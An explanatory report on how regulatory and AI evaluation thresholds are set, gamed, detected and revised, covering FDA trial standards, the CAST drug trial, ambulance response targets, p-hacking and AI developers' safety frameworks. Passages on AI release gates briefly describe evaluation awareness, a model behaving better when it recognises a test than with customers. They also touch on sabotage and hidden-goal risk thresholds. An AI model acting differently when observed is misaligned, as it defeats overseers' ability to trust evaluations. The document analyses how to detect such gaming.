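The two-trial standard dates from the 1960s, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, but Congress loosened it in 1997 to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence". *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

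In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial, the kind on which approval rests, plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for approving a drug. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that they expected the savings to bring a surge in drug development, since a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. They also argued that the number of trials is a poor guide to quality, because a weak control group, a dubious endpoint or an analysis plan written after the results came in can make four trials as misleading as one.

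That argument applies to repeating the same flawed trial, but not to running a second trial with a different design. The FDA's own draft says that positive results from two non-identical trials may be more persuasive, because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both. The high cost of trials is also useful because it discourages companies from testing drugs they don't believe in.

Much of the criticism concerned how the two officials made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported a two-page opinion article. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's drug centre, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence. He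 added that many of the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials. Because single-trial approvals were already common, critics doubted the promised surge. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) considered it unlikely, and the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills complained that the officials had cited no evidence for it.

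The draft guidance followed in June 2026. AMR.Solutions' *FDA Jun 2026 draft rev. 1 vs. Dec 2019 draft* (2026) shows that the 2019 version began with two trials, whereas the new one begins with a single trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets this as making the former exception the default.

The draft is stricter than the February announcement sounded. It generally expects one of two things in place of a second trial:

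- strong confirmatory evidence, usually from controlled trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs
- a highly persuasive trial, with an important outcome such as death or irreversible harm, consistent results across different groups of patients, and little missing data

Comments on the guidance closed on 22 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), and it is still a draft. Makary has left, and Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent successor during President Trump's term. Whether the change lets more useless drugs through will depend mostly on how strong the FDA requires confirmatory evidence to be in practice.

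### CAST

People who have had a heart attack often have premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with many premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed the beats would prevent these deaths. They were treating premature beats as a **surrogate endpoint**, a laboratory or clinical measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

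Two of the drugs were encainide and flecainide, which the FDA had approved for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recalls that the manufacturers marketed both drugs vigorously and that they also became extremely popular for suppressing benign premature beats. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

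The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out whether suppression saved lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's government sponsor, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder, few or no symptoms, and a heart that pumped less strongly than normal.
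2. Each patient openly tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine.
3. Patients continued only if a drug reduced their premature beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%.
4. The researchers then randomly gave each remaining patient either the drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had met the surrogate threshold on one of the drugs, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only patients who had met it entered the comparison. In April, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs.

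NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, over an average of ten months. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning.

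The investigators could not explain exactly how the drugs killed people. One plausible explanation is that premature beats are largely a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them leaves the damage in place, and the drugs can set off a fatal rhythm, especially when the heart is short of blood. This would be what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, because the beats stopped predicting death once doctors suppressed them directly.

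A second trial measuring premature beats would not have revealed the problem, because the drugs did suppress them. An approval threshold based on the 80% reduction could also have excluded beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack for reasons apparently unrelated to premature beats.

CAST continued with moricizine, which at first showed no significant excess of deaths. The investigators stopped that part early too, because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. After the 1989 results, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to reserve encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening rhythms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors then applied the result too broadly, to many kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied.

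The FDA was only partly responsible for the original mistake. It had not approved the drugs for people without symptoms, but once a drug is on sale, doctors can prescribe it for other uses.

### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

Companies usually win approval for a type 2 diabetes drug by showing that it lowers HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months. Lower glucose helps protect the eyes and kidneys, but HbA1c is a much weaker guide to heart disease, which kills many people with diabetes.

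*FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) recounts that a 2007 pooled analysis of earlier trials suggested that the widely used drug rosiglitazone increased heart attacks. The estimated rise in the odds was 43%, though the data were compatible with anything from 3% to 98%. *FDA guidance on cardiovascular risk of antidiabetic therapies* (Bailey, 2019) also points to ACCORD, a trial of about 10,000 high-risk patients, half of whom had treatment that aimed for near-normal HbA1c. The researchers ended that treatment early in 2008 because 257 of those patients had died, compared with 203 of the others.

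The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) responded with numerical limits on cardiovascular risk. A company had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on its drug with the rate in a control group, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. The drug could be approved only if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

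Both limits apply to the upper bound instead of the estimate, so they include a guard band. The FDA used two stages because the stricter limit requires far more patients or years. If a drug has no effect on heart risk and the two groups are equal in size, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or deaths for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611 for the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. The 1.8 limit got drugs to patients sooner but was a weak test of safety. With 122 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would have a 44% chance of passing. With 611 events, that drug would fail the 1.3 limit 97.5% of the time, but one that raised the risk by 10% would still pass about half the time.

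By March 2020, none of the required trials had found an increase in the cardiovascular risks the limits covered, but some had found effects that mattered more to patients. The FDA had asked for proof that such drugs did no unacceptable harm, and empagliflozin turned out to save lives. In a trial of 7,020 people published in 2015, 3.7% of those taking it died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. Saxagliptin comfortably met the 1.3 limit in a trial of more than 16,000 people, but the limit didn't count heart failure, which put 3.5% of those taking the drug in hospital, compared with 2.8% on placebo.

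The original concern also weakened in 2013, when the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone after a re-examination of a large trial found no higher risk of heart attack. The clean record of the later drugs could mean that few diabetes drugs harm the heart in this way, or that companies abandoned risky ones before a large trial. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because an abandoned drug never gets an outcome trial.

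The FDA asked its outside advisers to discuss the value of each limit, and in March 2020 it proposed dropping both, as Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports. The draft instead emphasised longer treatment and a wider range of patients in the trials before approval. This approach is cheaper and may reveal harms that counting heart attacks would miss. But without a large outcome trial, the FDA would be less likely to discover another drug with cardiovascular benefits like empagliflozin's.

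### Non-inferiority margins

The diabetes limits are an example of a non-inferiority margin, the largest disadvantage a regulator will accept in a new drug. Companies often use one when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The new drug passes if the confidence interval excludes any disadvantage, relative to the existing treatment, that is larger than the margin.

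Passing a trial against an older drug doesn't prove that the new drug works. The FDA's draft points out that two drugs can perform equally in a trial because neither had any effect. Under the draft, the design is credible only if the older drug has shown a large and consistent effect in similar patients.

The standard can also fall over time. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients, compared with 50% on placebo, and the margin is ten percentage points. A trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time will pass a drug that cures 78% about 74% of the time. That drug may then become the comparator for the next one. After five such steps the cure rate is 70%, and a third of the original benefit over placebo has been lost, although every drug passed its trial. The chance that all five pass is about 22%. Larger drops are less likely to pass: a drug five points worse than its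 comparator passes only 37% of the time. Quality can fall in the same way under the release gate that tolerates a two-point drop from the previous version.

The evidence suggests that such drift, often called biocreep, can happen but is not a general pattern. In a 2010 simulation study, Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson found that it was rare unless the comparator's effect changed between trials, as can happen with antibiotics when bacteria become resistant. The same year, Soonawala and colleagues pooled 170 published non-inferiority trials and found that the new treatments did almost exactly as well as the standard ones on average. New drugs can be better or worse than their comparators, and the gains seem to offset the losses. However, an average over many diseases could hide a decline in one of them, and trials with bad results are less likely to be published.

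A regulator can prevent most of the drift by requiring trials to compare each new drug with the best established drug, not the latest one, and by setting the margin as a share of that established drug's proven advantage over placebo.

### The case for surrogates and fixed levels

Measuring deaths instead of a surrogate often requires a very large trial. In CAST, 3.5% of the placebo group died in about ten months. Researchers would need roughly 16,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that prevented a quarter of those deaths. With a portable recorder, they can find out within days whether a drug suppresses premature beats. For a slow disease, waiting to count deaths could delay a good drug by years.

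Surrogates have sometimes served patients very well. In the 1990s, the FDA approved several HIV drugs because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood or raised the number of immune cells that the virus destroys. Combinations of these drugs helped cut the American death rate from HIV by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. The virus causes the illness, so a drug that removes most of it is very likely to help, whereas premature heartbeats were mostly a warning sign. In its draft, the FDA asks for evidence linking a drug's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients, which is a stronger requirement than showing that patients with worse surrogate readings do worse.

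The FDA also accepts less certain surrogates through accelerated approval, which began in 1992. A confirmatory trial follows this kind of approval, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. Regular approval can also rest on surrogates, but it doesn't automatically require a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

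The main advantage of a fixed significance level is predictability. A company knows before it spends $100 million what result it needs, and neither the company nor the regulator can change the threshold after seeing the data. An industry expert who spoke to Al-Faruque worried that a more flexible system would lead people to question any decision that departed from the stated policy.

But the same level can't suit every disease. For a fatal illness with no treatment, rejecting a working drug may do more harm than approving a useless one, and the FDA's draft allows a less strict level in some such cases if the company and the agency agree on it in advance. Suppose a rare disease has so few patients that a trial at the usual 2.5% level would detect a working drug only half the time. Raising the level to 10% would increase that to about 75%, but four times as many useless drugs would pass.

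## How can one tell that a threshold is being gamed?

No one can tell from a passing score on an AI test how the team reached it. Similarly, a drug trial passes with a p-value of 0.04 whether the company planned its analysis in advance or tried several and kept the best. An evaluator who suspects gaming has to look for other evidence. The table lists five signs, from weakest to strongest.

| Sign | What the evaluator needs | What else could cause it |
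|---|---|---|
| Bunching, an excess of results just on the passing side | Many scores, including those of failures | Honest effort aimed at the line, rounding, a judge that favours certain scores |
| The gated score rises but a held-out score doesn't | Both scores, before and after the change | Chance, different topics, errors in the held-out answer key |
| Failure on an independent retest | Outside testers using the same pass mark | Bad luck near the line, a changed product or test conditions |
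| Decline in qualities the gate doesn't measure | Records of those qualities from before the gate | Budget cuts, harder cases |
| Outcomes after release that don't follow the score | Checked outcomes for versions with different scores | Different users, or a metric that was never any good |

None of the five signs proves intent. Bunching is the weakest evidence because it shows only that the threshold affected the results. Outcomes are the strongest because they concern the property the evaluation is meant to measure, but they can be observed only once people are using the system.

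### A density test

If nobody aims at a threshold, about as many results should fall just above it as just below. McCrary turned this idea into a statistical test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007). For the bank's output gate, it would work like this:

1. Collect the score of every draft, including the withheld ones, and count them in narrow bins. The threshold of 0.8 must fall on the boundary between two bins.
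2. On each side of 0.8, fit a separate line to the counts in nearby bins, giving the most weight to the closest ones.
3. Extend both lines to 0.8. Call their heights f₋ just below the threshold and f₊ just above it. The jump is ln f₊ − ln f₋, which is zero if the distribution is smooth.
4. Divide the jump by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance would produce a jump that large less than 5% of the time.

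The standard error is approximately

√( (24/5) × (1/(n × h)) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) )

where n is the number of scores and h is the range of scores used on each side. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, describe a newer version that doesn't need bins.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. Winning margins in elections to the US House of Representatives showed no jump at zero, as one would expect when nobody can control the count precisely. Votes on bills inside the House showed a strong jump. Members can trade votes, and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly. An AI team that tests privately and submits only versions it expects to pass would produce the same pattern.

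The test can also miss manipulation. In one of McCrary's examples, teachers raise some pupils' scores above a pass mark and lower an equal number below it, so no jump appears. The test would likewise miss a more confident tone that raised all the bank's scores by a similar amount, because the whole distribution would shift without creating a jump.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. From 2002–03, the target counted heavily in published star ratings, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows that where nobody had altered the recorded times, the number of responses declined unevenly from one minute to the next. Where staff had "corrected" the times, there was a spike at eight minutes,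 which strongly suggests that they had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes as meeting the target.

Inspectors found such corrections in a third of ambulance services. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reported that the changes raised recorded performance by 2% to 6%, but that the inspectors also concluded that pressure from the target had contributed to significant real improvements. The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'* reported that during the inspections, the inspectors could not tell whether the errors came from deliberate fiddling or poor record-keeping.

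Investigators can test a spike at the threshold by comparing it with related measurements. Staffordshire was the first ambulance service to report meeting the response-time target. *The Performance of Staffordshire Ambulance Service* (Turner and Nicholl, 2002) found that in 1997 the number of responses recorded by the service dropped suddenly after nine minutes. When new standards made clear that the limit was eight minutes, the drop moved to eight. The distances that ambulances travelled showed no such break, so geography couldn't explain it. Total times from call to hospital showed no break either, and crews' recorded time at the scene had grown as response times fell. Some of the reduction therefore seemed to come from recording part of the response time as time at the scene.

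Part of the explanation was selective checking. Crews sometimes forgot to report their arrival, which made their response look slower than it was. Control-room staff checked for this mistake when a time was just over eight minutes, and corrected some of those times, but they didn't need to check times already under eight. Turner and Nicholl still estimated that Staffordshire reached at least 75% of emergencies in time, largely because of faster dispatch and better placement of ambulances.

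An AI team can make the same mistake by rechecking only the answers a judge marked wrong. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 448 of 500 questions right, two short of the 90% it needs. The team rechecks the 52 failures and finds three that the judge wrongly marked as errors, so the assistant passes with 451. Each correction is right, but if the judge also wrongly accepted three answers, the true score is still 448.

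Some gaming leaves no spike near the threshold. Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* reports that a later audit found staff in Staffordshire and two other areas had recategorised calls according to how quickly an ambulance arrived. When staff move a slow call out of the life-threatening category, it disappears from that category's distribution of response times instead of moving to the other side of the threshold.

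### Bunching that saved lives

English emergency departments had a similar target of admitting, discharging or transferring nearly all patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and found a very large spike in the number that ended at four hours.

This spike was mostly real. Staff who invented times would probably have used some final digits too often, but judging by the digits, fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The estimate assumes the patients doctors hurried through were similar to others who would have waited more than four hours. Observable characteristics such as age support that assumption but can't rule out every difference.

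Doctors also met the target by admitting patients who then received little extra hospital treatment, which suggests that they admitted some patients mainly to end the recorded wait. The spike therefore included both useful effort and gaming. A density test can't separate the two, because a patient treated faster and a patient admitted to end the wait both leave at three hours and 59 minutes.

### P-values from drug trials

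In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for similar patterns in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on a public registry. They converted each p-value into a z-score, which is higher when the evidence is stronger, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 1.96.

Most of the results were reassuring. There was no spike just above 1.96, unlike in studies of academic journals, so companies did not appear to be nudging results over the threshold. The smaller phase II trials showed no noteworthy jump there. Phase III trials, on which approval mainly depends, showed no statistically significant jump either when run by the ten largest companies.

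Phase III trials by smaller companies showed a significant jump in the number of results at the threshold. The number stayed higher above the threshold instead of spiking and then falling back, which suggests that some companies left failures out of the registry. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no meaningful jump.

Across all companies, 45.7% of phase II results were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. Gaming could produce this rise, but so could companies' tendency to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues matched the trials of each drug to estimate how much of the rise this selection explained. For the ten largest companies, selection explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 points of a 25.8-point rise remained unexplained.

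That remainder does not measure misconduct, because the calculation assumes that, after some adjustments, a drug's phase III z-score will on average match that of a similar phase II trial. Larger trials tend to produce higher z-scores for the same effect, while drugs that were lucky in phase II tend to do worse in phase III, and these two tendencies may not cancel out.

Adda and colleagues excluded Colgate-Palmolive's trials from their analysis because the company had reported 137 of its 150 p-values as exactly 0.05, apparently meaning "0.05 or less". Including them would have created a large spike at the threshold that looked like manipulation.

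### Few releases, many answers

A release gate rarely produces enough scores for a density test. Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant made 38 decisions, and no task success score came within 11 points of the threshold. For small samples, *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) mentions a binomial test, which in its simplest form assumes that a result near the threshold is equally likely to fall on either side. If five versions score near the threshold and all pass, the probability of a split that uneven in either direction is still 6%. Six passes out of six would bring it below 5%, but by then the assistant may have changed so much that the scores are no longer comparable. The test also works only if the team recorded its failed attempts.

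Output gates are much easier to test. Suppose 2% of the bank's drafts score in each 0.01-wide interval around the 0.8 threshold, and the test uses scores within 0.05 of the threshold. With 1,000 drafts, the standard error is 0.31, so the test would detect gaming only if there were about 84% more drafts just above the threshold than just below it. With a million drafts, it could detect a difference of 2%.

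At that scale, almost any irregularity will be statistically significant, even a harmless one. A judge model may give certain scores more often. GPT-5.2 often gave SkillCenter's skills a 4, which would have looked like bunching if the threshold had been 4 instead of 3. The bank can check for this by comparing scores from before and after it introduced the gate. A stronger test is to raise the threshold to 0.85. If the excess moves there after the assistant's next update, as the drop in Staffordshire's times moved from nine minutes to eight, the judge's tendency to give 0.8 can't be the cause.

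### A held-out score that stays at 90%

Suppose the bank now requires 95% for release. The old version of its assistant scores 91% on the 500 questions in the gated test, and the new version scores 96%. The bank also has 500 held-out questions that the team has never seen, and both versions get 90% of those right.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gated test | 91% (88.2–93.2%) | 96% (93.9–97.4%) |
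| Held-out test | 90% (87.1–92.3%) | 90% (87.1–92.3%) |

The brackets show 95% Wilson intervals. The new version's gap between the tests is six points, with a margin of error of about three, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the held-out questions might be harder, so the gap's growth from one point to six matters more than its size.

Since both versions answered the same questions, the bank can measure that growth more precisely by counting the answers that changed. Suppose that on the gated test, 35 answers go from wrong to right in the new version and 10 go from right to wrong, while on the held-out test 15 change in each direction. The gated score then rose by 5 ± 2.6 points and the held-out score by 0 ± 2.1. The difference between these changes is 5 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 8.4.

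The bank can conclude that much of the improvement probably didn't carry over to new questions. The new version also falls short of 95% on questions like the held-out ones, since even the top of that interval is 92.3%. If those questions resemble what customers ask, releasing it would be a false pass. The assistant may still have improved, because a real gain of two points would fit the results. The results also don't show that anyone cheated, since ordinary tuning against the gated questions would produce the same numbers.

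The gap may also have an innocent explanation. The team may have fixed answers about overdrafts, a topic that the held-out test barely covers. Or the held-out answer key may be wrong on many of the 50 questions that each version failed, which would keep even a perfect assistant from scoring much above 90%. Someone should read those failures before accusing the team. If the held-out test had only 100 questions, the six-point gap would have a margin of error slightly above six points, and chance alone could explain it.

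A held-out test detects tuning to particular questions, but not tuning to the metric. If the same judge marks both the original test and the held-out test and rewards a confident tone, that tone will raise both scores and leave no gap between them. Evaluation awareness can also prevent a gap, if the model recognises both tests and behaves better on them than it does with customers.

### Retests, neglected work and outcomes

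An independent retest, like those that many glucose meters failed, avoids some of these problems because outsiders choose the test cases and score them. But a product close to the threshold can fail by chance, so a single failure means little.

Independent measurements can also differ for reasons other than gaming. In 2004–05, English hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said their visit was that short. Bevan and Hood cite this gap as a reason to doubt the official figures. But two years earlier, when 139 of 158 hospital organisations officially reached 90%, the survey figure was 69%. The gap was already about 20 points, so part of it may come from differences in how patients and hospitals time a visit. The rise in the survey figure from 69% to 77% also suggests that waits did get shorter.

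Harm to unmeasured work is harder to dismiss when records link it to the target. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. The waiting-time figures showed only that new patients were being seen on time, but incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. The true number was probably higher.

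The bank's most direct check is to have staff mark 1,000 randomly chosen live answers from each version. If true accuracy had risen from 91% to 96%, the samples would almost certainly show an increase. If they show none, the higher score hasn't helped customers, unless customers have started asking harder questions. The comparison needs an earlier version because a metric can be useless from the start. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult critical care, but the ratings combined about 50 kinds of target and may never have tracked critical care.

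### When a metric stops informing

A metric can also lose its value without any clear sign of gaming. One warning sign is saturation, when nearly every system scores close to the maximum. If two assistants score 98% and 99% on 500 questions, they differ by only five answers, which is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level. If 3% of the key is wrong, an assistant that answers everything correctly should score about 97%, so a score of 99% suggests that it has learned the key's mistakes.

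Another warning sign is that the differences between versions shrink. Suppose the true accuracies of the bank's early versions average 80%, with a standard deviation of five points. If their test errors are independent, about 89% of the variation in their scores on 500 questions reflects real differences. If later versions average 96% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of only half a point, that share falls to about 25%, and their ranking by score is mostly due to chance.

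Saturation and shrinking differences can both result from real improvement, so neither shows that the assistant is bad. The bank can test whether the metric still detects a bad assistant by deliberately damaging a copy and running it through the gate. Maiorano, for example, damaged the support assistant by removing its safety rules. If the damaged copy scores about as well as the original, a pass no longer shows that an assistant is free of that fault.

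## When are thresholds revised, and how have AI developers changed theirs?

If the bank finds that its gate passes a deliberately damaged copy of the assistant, it should change the gate. But changing a gate can also be a way to game it, because a team whose system can't meet a threshold may ask for an easier one. Regulators and companies usually revise a threshold for one of four reasons:

- Something that passed went on to cause harm, as the 737 MAX did before the FAA tightened its guidance on pilots' responses.
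- Someone has found a better metric, such as the difference in an oximeter's average error between skin-tone groups.
- Everyone now passes, as happened with diabetes drugs before the FDA proposed dropping its limits on heart risk.
- The threshold has become costly to keep, for instance because it would delay a product while competitors release theirs.

Cost can be a legitimate reason to revise a threshold, since one that rejects too many good systems also does harm. But a high cost is not evidence that the old threshold was wrong, and an AI developer that would bear it also decides whether to revise its own threshold.

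### Anthropic's thresholds in 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It set two capability thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it.

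The table compares those thresholds with the ones in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.

| Risk | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same, but only for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
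| Weapons, upper threshold | Substantially improves the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |
| AI research, lower threshold | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None |
| AI research, upper threshold | Effective compute grows about 1,000-fold in a year | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
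| Sabotage by AI | None | AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Cyber attacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | None |

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that threshold.

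Crossing the threshold would have demanded little more of Anthropic, although the timing of the revision looks suspicious. Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by non-state attackers, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had published a report on that risk on 10 February. Version 3.0 also added the sabotage threshold, which covers much of the same risk.

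The more important change was to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected the upper weapons threshold to require a new level of safeguards, called ASL-4, with security against theft by states. Version 3.0 instead recommended security of roughly that strength for the whole industry, while Anthropic itself planned to extend its existing level, ASL-3, to more kinds of misuse. Anthropic said it would work towards the recommendations but could not "commit to following them unilaterally".

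Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

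Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considered it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

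### Two changes to the AI research threshold

In version 3.0, a model would reach the remaining AI research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had earlier estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress would be a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35²).

Readers pointed out that the phrase could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the pace of progress. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore described two ways to cross the threshold. Models could be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress could be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automated research could plausibly be the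 cause.

Version 3.4 added to the second route the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that rate was 35-fold a year, and that progress would now slow to 10-fold without AI's help but reaches 100-fold with it. This would cross the threshold under the April wording, which required 10², or 100-fold, but not under the July wording, which also requires 35², or 1,225-fold.

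Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI offset a slowdown from other causes, progress might stay steady instead of accelerating. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

The July condition can only make the threshold harder to cross. However, it returns the required growth to near the 1,000-fold of version 2.2, so the April wording was unusually strict on this point. The larger loosening since 2025 is the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold, which a model would probably reach much earlier.

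Anthropic's tests are becoming less useful for applying its threshold, however the threshold is worded. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) noted that its methods for assessing research ability were saturating. By August its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When every model does well on a test of dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is below the threshold.

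Anthropic also tests whether models can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The policy sets no pass mark for such a test, so Anthropic's staff have to judge what 62.8% means.

### The novel weapons threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the upper weapons threshold at a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. The weapon had to be capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the threshold to a model that could stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, a group of perhaps hundreds of people, in designing and deploying a novel weapon. Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern".

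The new threshold is narrower in that a model that sped up a competent team's work without replacing a specialist could have crossed the old one but might not cross the new one. It is also broader, because it covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, not only far worse ones. Mowshowitz accepts a team that lacks a specialist as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

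A threshold can also be falsely reassuring if the safeguards it triggers don't work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. After discovering the gap, Anthropic revised its February rating of the risk from non-novel weapons but did not change the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

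OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Under the first, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. The second kept only the high and critical levels and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules on how models behave and how people may use them.

The second version also changed the threshold for High cyber ability. Previously, a model reached it by developing valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or by carrying out a complete attack from a detailed plan. The new wording, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), classifies a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.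 The new threshold is arguably easier to reach, so this change may have made the framework stricter.

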